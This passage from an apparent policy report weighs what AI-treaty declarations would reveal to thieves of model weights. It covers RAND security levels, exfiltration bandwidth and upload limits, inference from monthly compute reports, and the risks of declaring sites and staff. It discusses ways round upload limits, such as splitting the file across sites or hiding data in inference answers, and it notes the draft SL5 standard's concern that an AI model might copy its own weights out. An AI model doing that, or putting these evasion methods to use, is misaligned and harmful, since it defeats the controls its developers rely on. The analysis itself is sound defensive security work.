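| Supply chain attacks | Who the suppliers are | What their products and staff can reach |
| Human intelligence | Which staff have access | What might persuade, pressure or deceive them |

In most rows, the location column gives a thief only a starting point. A thief who knows who the suppliers are, for example, still has to check each one for a weakness. Location is most useful for human intelligence, where it identifies a person the thief can approach directly.

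Some of the AI-specific attacks don't require the thief to know where the weights are. A thief can ask a public model many questions and use the answers to work out its weights or train an imitation. RAND reports that researchers used this method to recover one component of several OpenAI models with ordinary customer access. Its experts' opinions on whether the method could yield a whole model ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible.

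The access column mixes knowledge about one company with knowledge that works almost anywhere. A flaw in a widely used operating system can give an attacker access to thousands of organisations, and the big intelligence services collect such flaws in advance. RAND notes that Chinese law requires people who find unreported flaws to tell the state before they tell the manufacturer, and that the US government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for use. A state with a stockpile of flaws already has much of the knowledge in the access column, but to choose which flaw to use, it needs information about the particular company, such as the software and suppliers it relies on. An inventory of the company's software may be more useful to that state than the address of the company's data centre, which the state can probably find anyway.

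Better security means a thief has to know more. RAND's benchmarks call for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If a thief had an even chance of beating each layer, the chance of beating them all would be 25 per cent at SL3, about 6 per cent at SL4 and 0.4 per cent at SL5. Real layers are rarely as independent as this calculation assumes. The researchers were particularly concerned about special access given to staff for emergencies or legal compliance, because it can bypass several layers at once. They also recommend that companies treat the details of the weight security system as sensitive from SL4 upwards.

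### Getting two terabytes out

The size of model weights gives them a protection that ideas lack. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, notes that nobody can memorise terabytes of numbers or pass them on in conversation, and that a file that large is harder to send out unnoticed.

How much harder depends on the speed of the connection. The file in the worked example contains 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. A thief could send it in about four and a half hours at 1 gigabit per second, but would need 185 days at 1 megabit per second. This is why one of RAND's SL4 measures limits output in hardware, so that no software can lift the limit.

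RAND's experts disagreed sharply over such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with ordinary business, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. The answer may depend on what the model is used for. At four bytes per token, a 1-megabit-per-second connection carries about 31,000 tokens of text a second, which is plenty for a research team but far too little for a product with millions of users.

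As well as how to get in, a thief facing a limit like this needs to know how fast data can leave, who monitors it, and whether anyone checks drives at the door. The thief may also try to steal the key to an encrypted copy. Many experts doubt that a full set of weights could leak through a machine's electrical or acoustic emissions, according to RAND, but a decryption key is small enough to leak that way.

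### Work on Security Level 5

In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that companies would probably need help from the national security community to do so. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* has since proposed a national programme to get there. In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first draft of a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets out the measures that take longest to prepare. They aim for leading laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

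Under the draft, a thief who knew which building held the weights would still know very little of what mattered. The draft would place the weights in enclaves, small isolated zones inside a network with no outside connection. Each enclave would occupy a single facility, run only tested and signed software, and have a physical limit on how much data could leave. Larger transfers would have to go on encrypted drives. Staff would need the highest of five grades of vetting to enter the protected areas unescorted, and even then could not work there alone.

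Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough to keep out a state's agents, or whether any long-distance connection between sites can withstand a determined state. They find that current commercial AI chips do not meet their requirements. They also count AI models among the possible thieves, since a model might try to copy its own weights out. Such a model would be an insider and would not have to find the weights first, but this draft contains no measures aimed specifically at it.

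*AI Security Priorities* (2026) goes further and argues that private firms cannot reach SL5, because only governments can provide the necessary counterintelligence support and because a company that pays for each extra layer of protection receives only part of the benefit. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) offers a design for facilities that would run finished models at SL5, using one-way data links.

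Other groups are working on more ordinary protection. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats AI data centres as a distinct class of infrastructure because they concentrate so much value in one place, and expects both states and skilled insiders to attack them. In July 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft analysis of threats and security gaps, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026). NIST's programme for a workshop that month (2026) includes a talk on a RAND standard for SL3.

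These are drafts, designs and proposals. Until someone builds such facilities, a state that makes weight theft a top priority will face defences designed for weaker attackers, and will need less access information than it would need against a facility built to the SL5 plans.

### Code and ideas as a separate target

A company could protect its weights perfectly and still have the methods it used to make them stolen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's framework in 2026 to cover these methods, which they call algorithmic insights. With the help of 20 experts, they identified 44 attack vectors. Most also apply to weights, but six are new, mainly because people can communicate insights to each other. Five of the six are former employees, leading questions in conversation, glances at someone's screen, surveillance from inside the building, and surveillance from outside it.

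A complete training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which nobody is likely to memorise. But some of the ideas that make it valuable take only a few sentences to explain, and an engineer can leave with those in memory. The code is also tiny compared with the weights. At 40 characters a line, 50,000 lines come to 2 megabytes, a millionth of the size of the file in the worked example. The connection that would need 185 days to leak the weights could leak the code in 16 seconds.

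Limits on output therefore hardly matter to a thief who wants methods. Location information comes much closer to being sufficient, because the whole operation may consist of finding the right person and getting them to talk. The experts consistently rated human intelligence the greatest threat. They also judged several attack vectors feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs, because they exploit mistakes such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems. These ratings are coarse because each expert answered only yes or no, and the researchers combined the answers into a five-point scale.

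The distinction matters for a treaty because the MIRI draft would have parties hand over all the training code for every reportable run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that stolen methods are of little use to a thief without chips and engineers. But a rival state with its own AI industry has both.

### Two incidents in autumn 2026

In early October 2026 Cathedral, a security start-up, told Anthropic that it had got into the company's internal systems. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's staff tried for a few days to break in and failed. They then used AI agents, which found a way in through third-party business software in less than 12 hours. The agents reached meeting transcripts, internal messages, and details of salaries and job offers, but not model weights or source code.

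The two companies disagree about how much this matters, according to Inc. Russia's summary of a Washington Post report. Anthropic says that Cathedral overstated the consequences for national security and broke the rules of its bug-reporting programme by not disclosing everything it had done. It also says that its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Cathedral says that it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Both have something to gain from their version, because Cathedral sells cyber security to the US government and Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, the security chief of another AI company, studied the findings and called them serious.

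In RAND's terms, this was a supply chain attack that mostly yielded target and location information. Messages about new models could help a thief choose what to steal, and salary records could help identify senior staff or people with a grievance. None of this gives access to the weights. Cathedral was looking for flaws to report, but a real thief would have used the messages and names to plan the next step. The incident shows that Anthropic's business systems were easier to enter than its own software, but not how far a thief could have gone from there.

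RAND's attacker classes compare an operation to a certain number of people working for a certain time. In this intrusion, Cathedral's agents did in hours what its staff had not managed in days. If Nevo is right to expect that AI will strengthen attackers with few resources, an operation with a small staff and budget may now belong in a higher class than it would have in 2024. The feasibility scores date from that year and probably understate what such groups can do.

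The other case involves an insider. On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found a recording device hidden behind a television in a conference room, and federal agents later arrested one of its engineers, Abdulrahman Alfozan. He is charged with intercepting conversations, or trying to. According to AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, the criminal complaint alleges that he used a productivity tool to ask about building addresses, meeting rooms and calendars. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

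Prosecutors say they found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations, many about possible trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). They also say he was in frequent contact with people linked to the Saudi government. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia. His lawyer told the court that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he did, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). On 24 November a judge ruled that he could leave jail on a $1 million bond.

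If the allegations are true, the questions about rooms and calendars were meant to find out where conversations took place, rather than where the weights were stored. A hidden microphone suits a thief who wants methods or business plans, which people discuss aloud. It could pick up a name or a careless remark that helps someone else reach the weights, but it cannot record the weights themselves. The case reveals little about how well OpenAI protects its weights, since neither the charge nor the evidence prosecutors have described suggests that Alfozan tried to reach them.

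## What a model's existence, number of copies and training compute tell a thief

Three of the five facts that a declaration could cover are that a model exists, how many copies there are, and how much compute went into training it. These facts can help a thief choose a target or time an operation, even though none of them contains an address or a password. How much they help depends on what the thief already knew.

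### Existence

Companies advertise the models they sell, so declaring a released model tells a thief nothing new. Declaring an unreleased model can alert a thief to a target they didn't know existed. That model is often the developer's best, and rivals cannot yet pay to use it.

In December 2026 Anthropic published charts that included three unreleased models, dated August, September and November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. The November model scored 186.3 on the company's capabilities index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its strongest released model. Anthropic's released Fable models gained 9.5 points between June and November. At that pace, the November model is between three and four months ahead of Fable 5.2, which is roughly the extra lead a thief would get by stealing it instead.

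The charts probably surprised few intelligence services, because people who follow the industry assume that leading laboratories have better models in-house than they have released. By June, METR had already studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

Suppose a thief is 95 per cent sure that a famous laboratory has an unreleased model worth stealing, and an operation against such a model would succeed one time in ten. Declaring that the model exists raises the thief's chance of getting it from 9.5 to 10 per cent. If the developer is instead a military laboratory that the thief thinks has only a 5 per cent chance of having such a model, the declaration raises the thief's chance from 0.5 to 10 per cent, which may be enough to make the operation worth planning. Declaring existence is therefore most dangerous for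 developers that nobody suspects, who are also the ones a verifier would most like to hear about.

The date of the declaration also matters, because the MIRI draft would have a party report a large training run before it begins. The run in the worked example takes 74 days, and a state that learns of it in advance can spend that time looking for a way to steal the file as soon as it is finished.

### Number of copies

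Each extra copy gives the developer another place to defend. RAND lists controls such as isolating the systems that process weights, restricting entry to sensitive areas, and posting guards, and the developer has to repeat these wherever it keeps a copy. If each of twelve copies had a 2 per cent chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the others, the chance of losing at least one would be about 22 per cent. That risk exists even if no thief knows how many copies there are, so treaty drafters have to consider how much it would increase if a thief knew the number.

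Revealing the number of copies usually increases the risk of theft only a little. If a model has millions of users, a thief will already assume that there are many copies. The number is more informative for an unreleased model. One or two copies suggest that the developer is guarding the model closely. Forty suggest that the weights have already reached the ordinary data centres that will serve customers, where they are exposed to more people and connected machines. The number would also tell a thief who has found one copy and failed to get in whether it is worth looking for another.

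A change in the number of copies can be more useful to a thief than the number itself. If it jumps from two to forty between declarations, a launch is probably close, and the thief can infer that little time remains to steal the model before it goes on sale. This is only modest help to a thief, but declaring the number also gives the verifier little assurance, because the verifier cannot confirm that it is complete.

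### How long two terabytes take to copy

The number of copies also affects how fast a thief can get the weights out. Copying the 2 TB file takes about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second. At 10 megabits per second, it takes about 18.5 days, which gives the company more time to notice the steady, unexplained transfer.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* describes more than 100 security controls, one of which is based on this idea. The company limits how fast data can leave the systems holding its weights, and blocks suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. It called these limits preliminary and hoped to lower them until a thief would struggle to finish before being noticed. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* notes that even a loose limit is an obstacle, because the thief has to take up a substantial share of the outgoing traffic.

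Extra copies weaken this defence if each site has its own limit. A thief who broke into twelve sites could take a different twelfth of the file from each. At 10 megabits per second per site, the thief would have the whole file in about a day and a half. A company with many copies therefore needs to watch the total data leaving all its sites.

A limit on the total amount of data is stricter than a limit on speed. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes ever leave a data centre, a thief cannot have taken more than that by any method. That would be half a per cent of the example's 2 TB file. In *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, Karvonen (2024) calculates that a thief restricted to 1 gigabyte a day would need 2,000 days to remove 2 TB. The model would have little value after those five and a half years, though compressing the weights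 would shorten the theft.

Customers make such limits difficult. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) identifies the thief's main advantage as the enormous number of requests that users expect to make each day, since the answers can hide stolen data. Text is much easier to compress than weights, so a company that compresses its answers can set a tighter limit without cutting customers off. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also suggests having a weaker model write the text that customers see, while the most capable models answer only very short questions from it.

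A thief who knows the size of the file can estimate how long the theft will take and check that nothing is missing. A declaration of training compute gives only a loose idea of this size. If *r* is the number of training tokens per active parameter, the rule *C* ≈ 6*ND* gives

*N* ≈ √(*C* / 6*r*).

For *C* = 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and *r* between 10 and 100, the model has about 290 to 920 billion active parameters. If the whole model is one to ten times as large as the active part, the file could be from 0.3 to 9 TB at one byte per parameter. The copying time is therefore uncertain by a factor of about thirty, even if the compute figure is exact.

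### Training compute

A thief with several possible targets could rank them by training compute. How well this works depends on how precisely the compute is declared.

| Declaration for the worked model | What a thief could learn |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | The model is one of the large ones |
| Between 3 × 10²⁵ and 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Roughly where it stands among them |
| 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Its exact rank by compute and, with test scores, how efficient the developer's methods are |

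How useful "above 10²⁵" is to a thief also depends on how many other models are above that line. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will be above it by the end of 2028. A thief who learns that a model is one of two hundred has learnt very little. If a treaty set its threshold so high that only three models passed it, the same kind of statement would narrow the thief's search to those three.

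Ranking models by training compute has also become less reliable as algorithms have improved. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might stay among the leaders without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP. A thief who chose the model trained with the most compute could therefore miss the best one. For released models, public test results are a better guide, so compute is mostly useful when no scores are available.

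An exact figure for training compute can reveal more about a developer's methods than about the model's weights. If two models perform equally well, and one took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and the other 2 × 10²⁶, the first developer's methods are about four times as efficient. A thief would then know whose code and ideas to go after. A rival government could also gauge how far the country's developers have come and how much they could do with more chips.

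Even a threshold can reveal how efficient a company's training methods are. When McCandlish disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, outsiders had generally assumed more, so the disclosure suggested that the company's methods were better than they had thought. IT之家 reports that McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors and accepted that the disclosure would hurt the company competitively.

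Someone can also combine vague statements to get a more precise estimate. According to a note posted by Willison (2025), Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If a chip like those in the worked example costs $2 an hour, $20 million to $50 million buys 10 to 25 million chip-hours, or about 1.4 × 10²⁵ to 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The rough cost therefore narrows the estimate from anything below 10²⁶ FLOP to a range within a factor of three.

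### What monthly reports give away

Collateral inference works the same way. Daley argues in War on the Rocks that repeated narrow reports could reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments and, through records of when chips are available and when they fail, how reliable a country's computing base is. Combined with scientific publications, supply movements, power data, satellite images and hiring, the reports may show when new models are due or how quickly the state could mobilise its chips.

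Suppose a treaty requires the company in the worked example to report how much compute it uses for training each month. It files these figures:

| Month | Training compute (10²⁵ FLOP) |
|---|---|
| August | 0.4 |
| September | 1.4 |
| October | 2.5 |
| November | 2.3 |
| December | 0.4 |

No report mentions a new model. But the August and December figures suggest that routine experiments use about 0.4 a month, which leaves 1.0 in September, 2.1 in October and 1.9 in November for other work, a total of 5.0. If this other work ran steadily throughout October, it used about 0.068 a day. At that rate, September's share took about 15 days and November's about 28, so the run began around 16 September and ended around 28 November. The daily rate matches about 20,000 chips at 40 per cent of full speed. An analyst has therefore worked out the run's dates, size and hardware from five rounded numbers.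 The run actually took 74 days and 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The analyst now knows that a finished file has probably existed since the end of November. Power data might show which data centre became busier in mid-September, and job advertisements might suggest what the model is for. When the company releases the model, the analyst learns how long it waits to sell a model after finishing a run. After two or three cycles, a thief could predict when the next valuable, unreleased file will exist.

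Making the reports less precise helps only partly. If the company had to report only whether it used more than 10²⁵ FLOP for training that month, its answers would be no, yes, yes, yes, no. A thief could not easily infer the size of the run from these answers, but could still tell in which months it started and ended. Annual reports would hide the dates, but a verifier might then learn of a forbidden run many months after it finished. The company may be best protected when several large runs overlap, because they would be much harder to separate.

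OpenAI recently published another kind of short series in *Perplexity and Intelligence*: the pretraining loss of its models, going back to GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures, leaving out an unreleased internal model. They found a bend in February 2026, after which the loss fell by 0.156 a year instead of 0.022, about seven times as fast. Outsiders could therefore date a sharp change in the company's progress from a short list of numbers, although they could not explain the change from those numbers. OpenAI credits mainly long-term research and investment in compute.

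Including just a few unreleased models can change how fast a lab appears to be progressing. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could pass for steady progress with one jump, but that the internal ones make the acceleration visible. A declaration that gave the date and ability of every unreleased model would give a rival this more accurate view of a lab's progress.

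A rival can also keep the reports and analyse them again with better AI, as Daley warns. By then the old weights may be worth little, but the habits the reports reflect may not have changed. In 2028, an analyst could match each rise in the 2026 figures to a model released since, and use the pattern to interpret the latest figures. A treaty cannot simply forbid such analysis, because the same tools help a verifier find forbidden runs. Daley's remedy is filterability, which would let the inspected party check what the monitors had kept.

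### Judging the added harm

A capable rival can infer much of this without a treaty. OpenAI has disclosed its computing capacity as electrical power, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* records as 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. *Over eight months of progress in two* uses Anthropic's total supply of compute to guess that its Mythos model took about 10²⁷ FLOP to train. An intelligence service can also use satellite images, intercepted messages and informants.

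But such estimates can be badly wrong. *Over eight months of progress in two* presents its figure as speculation, and McCandlish says that outsiders usually overestimate Anthropic's compute. A declaration can therefore help even a rival that already has an estimate, by confirming or correcting it.

What matters is the difference that the disclosure makes. Let *K* be everything a particular thief already knows, *d* the disclosed fact and *L* the loss if the weights are stolen. The added harm is

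*L* × [*P*(theft | *K* and *d*) − *P*(theft | *K*)],

where *P* is the probability of theft given what the thief knows. A closely guarded secret adds nothing if the thief has already worked it out, or if knowing it would not change what the thief does. The military laboratory in the earlier example scores badly on this test and the famous laboratory scores well, although both declare the same kind of fact.

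Anthropic's latest delay shows how a disclosure could help a verifier while telling a thief little new. The company announced on 30 November that it had moved the start of training for its next flagship model from November to January, UA.News reports. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company ever saw the original date or will see the run begin, so the public has only the company's word for the pause. Monthly compute reports would give a verifier independent evidence that the pause had happened. They would also tell a thief roughly when the run began, but Anthropic has already announced the month.

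Developers already weigh disclosures like this, though they worry more about competitors than about thieves. OpenAI accepted that its figures would give competitors a clearer picture, but judged the need for shared safety measures more urgent. When METR assessed Anthropic, the company provided test scores for unreleased models but kept the causes of its faster progress out of the public report. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish feared giving others a roadmap. A month later, Anthropic itself published scores for three unreleased models. It seems more willing to reveal its progress than its methods, and declarations of existence and compute mostly concern progress.

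A treaty party would find the test harder to apply, because it does not know what its rival knows. It could ask its own analysts to estimate a fact from outside sources before deciding whether to disclose it. If they came close, the rival probably could too. The party would also have to consider leaks, because criminals know less than an intelligence service and would learn more from a leaked declaration. Most of them, though, would still have no way to get access to the weights.

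The party also cannot judge each report separately. Each monthly figure in the example would probably have passed the test, since little can be learned about a training run from one number, but the five together were enough to date the run to within a day or so. The test therefore has to cover the whole series of reports that a party will file, along with any other information a rival can combine with them.

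## Storage sites, custody and staff: where the two needs meet

The other two facts a declaration could cover, where each copy is stored and who has custody of it, are closer to what a thief needs. With an address and a name, a thief knows where to go and whom to approach. A verifier wants some of the same information, so drafters have to decide how much detail to require.

Declarations should be written on the assumption that a rival's intelligence service will read them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft, would create a central technical body to receive declarations. The body would have to pass everything it received, unfiltered, to the United States and China, to support verification efforts that build on their existing intelligence services.

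### How precisely to locate a copy

| Level | What the verifier gains | What the thief gains |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Whether a copy has crossed a border | Almost nothing |
| Campus | A place to photograph, compare with chip records and inspect | A place to watch, with staff and suppliers to identify |
| Building | Less searching on a large or shared campus | Which entrances, cables and cooling systems matter |
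| Room | Nothing until an inspector arrives | Where to plant a device or listen through a wall |
| Machine | A way to find a particular copy on the day of a test | Which hardware and software to attack |
| Network address | Nothing | A starting point for a remote attack |

Most of the verifier's gains come from the first two levels, country and campus. Knowing which country holds the weights is enough to check a ban on sending them abroad. Knowing the campus, a site with one or more data centres, is enough to compare satellite images and power use with the declared number of chips. In an early stage of MIRI's plan, which would work at the campus level, the United States and China would exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems. The reports would give the locations and capacities of data centres but no weights or algorithms.

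The verifier needs location details more specific than the building only during a visit, when the host can lead the way to the right room. A thief gets much more from a permanent record of those details, because a serious operation can take a year. For SL4, RAND advises companies to keep the machines that hold weights out of sight of windows and away from thin walls shared with outsiders, to make eavesdropping harder. A thief who knows the room can look for such weaknesses. A standing declaration should therefore name only the campus, or the building if several organisations share the campus.

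Rivals went further under START I, the 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear weapons. A classified agreement provided for the exchange of coordinates and site diagrams for declared weapons, though a diagram of a missile base can't help anyone copy the missiles.

A party could also prove a location less precise than a campus. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe chips that would answer signals from servers around the world, so that a verifier could estimate each chip's position from the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A chip that answers within 2 milliseconds must be within 200 kilometres of the server, since the signal has to go there and back. The owner could make a chip seem further away by delaying its answer, but could not make it seem closer. With well-placed servers,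 this would show that a chip was still in the declared country without identifying the campus. The method locates chips rather than files, and it fails if someone extracts the secret key that identifies the chip. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought secure versions were at least two years away.

### Campuses that rivals can already find

Declaring a large campus tells a rival little new. An H100 uses 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw 7 megawatts before counting the cooling. Sites of that size usually have electrical substations and give off a distinctive amount of heat, both of which satellites can detect. The MIRI draft says intelligence services can probably find sites with as little computing power as 10,000 H100s. It says detection is uncertain at 1,000 and likely to be quite difficult below 100.

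This is a judgement by policy researchers, and the draft's first author, Aaron Scher, was more cautious a year earlier. In their 2024 study, Scher and Thiergart suggested that searching for data centres might work if it only had to find those with more than 50,000 AI chips. If smaller sites mattered too, they feared, a state could too easily build secret ones or hide AI chips among ordinary computers. Both estimates concern sites that a state may be trying to conceal. Companies that sell AI services rarely hide their big campuses, so declaring them would reveal very little.

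A duty to declare every storage site would expose much more. The model in the worked example can run on 25 H100s, and storing its 2 TB file takes only a drive, so no satellite could find the cluster or the drive. The declared list would include backups and small research clusters that a rival might never have discovered, some of which may have weaker defences than the main campus.

### What the campus still gives away

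Even a rival that knows every large campus may not know which one holds a particular model's weights. Naming that campus would save a thief the cost and risk of checking the others, which matters most to an operation on a limited budget.

The chip register in the MIRI draft could reveal much the same thing indirectly, because it covers the number of chips at each site and how they are linked. If only two of a company's campuses had 20,000 suitably linked chips, a rival could infer that the finished file of the worked model first existed at one of them.

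A thief who knows which campus holds the weights can study the people and companies that serve it. RAND describes how attackers posing as overnight cleaners at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London installed keystroke recorders in an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. Hackers got into Target, an American retailer, through its heating and ventilation system and obtained the financial details of 110 million customers. At a data centre, a thief might target the firm that maintains the cooling, which he could identify by watching the gate. If the company has ten campuses, watching all their gates takes ten times the effort.

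Sabotage requires less information than theft, because the attacker doesn't have to reach the weights file or get it out. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm their rivals. Such an adversary needs only the campus's location. The MIRI draft treats this vulnerability as an advantage, since other states could more easily disable chips in a few known places if a party tried to build a superintelligence in breach of the agreement. A party that declares its chips has to accept this risk, but it need not add to it by revealing which campus matters most.

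A treaty can therefore require the locations of campuses with large numbers of chips without requiring a list of the models each one holds. The verifier would not need that list to check compliance with a duty to declare models or a cap on training. A duty to test models before deployment is harder to verify because the verifier has to check copies where they run, but the company could identify those sites shortly before a visit.

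Scher and Thiergart also recommend building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites and other computing, so that monitoring them reveals less about unrelated work. This makes a thief's job slightly easier, because a campus used only for AI is an obvious place to look for weights. The benefit probably outweighs that risk, since a state with nothing else to hide on a campus has less reason to keep inspectors out.

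### Custody and named staff

A party can describe custody at three levels: the organisation responsible for the weights, the office within it that handles questions about them, and the people who can access the weights. The verifier needs to know the organisation so that someone is accountable for a false declaration, and the office, such as that of the chief information security officer, so that it knows where to send questions. A thief usually gains little from either, because the company that trains a famous model is publicly known. A thief would learn more if the custodian were unexpected, such as a contractor that had quietly received a copy from the government.

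A list of names is much more dangerous. RAND's measures for SL3 would allow only 20 people to make copies of the weights, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 100 to run their own code on them through a channel with limited output. In a company with 1,000 employees, a recruiter who picked people at random would have to approach about 48, on average, to reach one of the 20 who can make copies. If each of the others had a 5 per cent chance of reporting the approach, the company would receive more than two reports on average. A real recruiter would do better by reading professional profiles, but a list of the 20 would make the search unnecessary.

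According to RAND, operations against people often begin by identifying those who have access and are vulnerable or influential in some way. The recruiter can offer money, threaten the person or their family, or lie about who is asking. Someone who thinks AI should advance more slowly might agree to help what looked like a campaign group, without realising it was a front for a foreign intelligence service.

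Under the MIRI draft, verifiers would need researchers' names to enforce the ban on certain research, because satellites can't photograph it. They wouldn't need names to verify a cap on training compute. American and Chinese officials could interview people who have worked on restricted topics or now work on related ones, monitor their employment, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The draft estimates that leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

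Many of their names are already public. MIRI based its estimate partly on published credits, such as the 470 contributors that OpenAI listed for GPT-5 and the 1,135 that Google listed for Gemini 1.5. These people can't necessarily copy weights, which may be a job for security or infrastructure engineers. An interview list would therefore be more useful for stealing a company's methods than its weights.

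Unlike published credits, employment records show who has recently lost a job. There is a good reason to collect them. The MIRI draft cites as a precedent the International Science and Technology Center, which governments set up in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work and so reduce the risk of proliferation. But an intelligence officer looking for people with money troubles or a grievance would want the same records, and a ban on frontier research would put many more researchers in that position.

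Interviews could also make recruitment harder to recognise. RAND wants companies to train their staff to notice and report suspicious approaches. Under the draft, it would become normal for foreign officials to ask staff about their work, and the officials' government could offer asylum and money to anyone who exposed a violation. A recruiter could use the interview to find out who seemed unhappy, then return later under another name. Scher and Thiergart propose holding interviews on neutral ground with guarantees of safety. This would protect witnesses from their own government, but might also leave them more exposed to the foreign one.

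Withholding names would weaken verification, mainly because the inspected party would have more control over whom the verifier meets. Suppose 200 of a country's 5,000 researchers secretly work on a banned project, and the verifier interviews 50 researchers at random. The chance of meeting at least one of the 200 is about 87 per cent, although that person may not admit anything. If the inspected party can leave the 200 off the list, the chance is zero. A numbered list without names would let the verifier choose at random but not check that the list was complete. With names, the verifier could compare the list with published papers and ask about anyone missing, or notice that several specialists in one subject had left their jobs at the same time.

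The inspected party could name researchers whose work is already public, and give only the number of staff who matter because they have access to weights. That would suit a research ban, which mostly concerns the researchers, better than a ban on transferring weights, because the 20 people who can make an illegal copy are also the best placed to reveal one. A whistleblower programme may be the safest way to reach them, because they can come forward without appearing on any list. Scher and Thiergart think such programmes could be ready within a year.

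### Network layout

Network traffic in a data centre can show whether its chips are training a model or running one. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange enormous amounts of data, because they work on different parts of the task and repeatedly combine their results to adjust the weights. A group of chips running a finished model only has to receive a user's text and send back an answer. The MIRI draft would therefore allow measurements of network activity and limits on the speed of connections between chips.

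Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else. Suppose the outside link carries 1 gigabit per second. If the company in the worked example adjusts the weights once every 50 million tokens, its training run involves 340,000 adjustments. Each adjustment means sending a full set of changes for 2 trillion parameters, which takes about 4.4 hours at one byte per parameter, so the run would last more than 170 years. The same link could carry about 31 million tokens of text a second, more than enough to answer users.

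This margin could shrink quickly, because developers are learning to train models across distant sites. If the groups exchanged their results only once every 500 adjustments, the run would take about four months. Lowering the limit to 10 megabits per second would lengthen the run back to 34 years. The tighter limit would also slow anyone trying to copy the weights out.

To check the limit, the verifier has to know the speed of every link out of a group, but not the addresses of the machines, the make of the equipment or the location of an unreleased model. The verifier also has to be confident that there are no other links, since one hidden cable would defeat the limit. The surest way to check is to trace the cables, which gives the verifier a fairly complete plan of the network. A thief would value the same plan because it shows where an isolated network connects to the outside world. Separating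 what the verifier needs from what a thief could use is therefore harder for network layout than for location or custody, since the verifier may have to see the whole plan to confirm that the limit is being met.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

There is an old argument that giving away such a plan should do no harm. In 1883 the Dutch-born linguist and cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published a list of requirements for military ciphers. One was that the method could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Only the key, a short secret that its users can easily change, has to stay hidden. Modern encryption follows this principle. Its standard methods are public, and experts trust them largely because so many people have tried and failed to break them.

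Applied to weights, the principle implies that a company should improve its security if that security depends on hiding the company's plans. RAND partly agrees. It says that at SL3, a company should give outside testers its design, its code and an employee's login, and ask them to attack the system. Each independent layer of security should hold even if all the others have failed.

Yet from SL4 upwards, RAND also wants companies to keep the sensitive details of these defences secret and to run some monitoring systems that most employees cannot see. The two pieces of advice are compatible. A company should design its defences as if a thief had the plans, but it should also make those plans hard to get.

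Real systems often fall short of Kerckhoffs's standard. Anyone can inspect the code of OpenSSL, which secures much of the internet's traffic, yet RAND counts 21 reports of high-severity flaws in it over nine years. Attackers reportedly exploited one OpenSSL flaw, Heartbleed, for months before its disclosure in 2014.

Plans make such flaws easier to use. Suppose a state has a secret way into one in ten of the products that data centres use, and the route to the weights depends on 20 products. If the flaws are spread at random, the state has an 88 per cent chance of being able to get into at least one of the 20. Its hackers can use a plan to find out which, and prepare the attack at home. Otherwise they have to probe the network, and each probe may give them away.

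Human error can lead to a breach even when the design is sound. According to RAND, an attack on the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years. Knowing whose computer to target was probably more useful to the attacker than knowing how LastPass encrypted its passwords.

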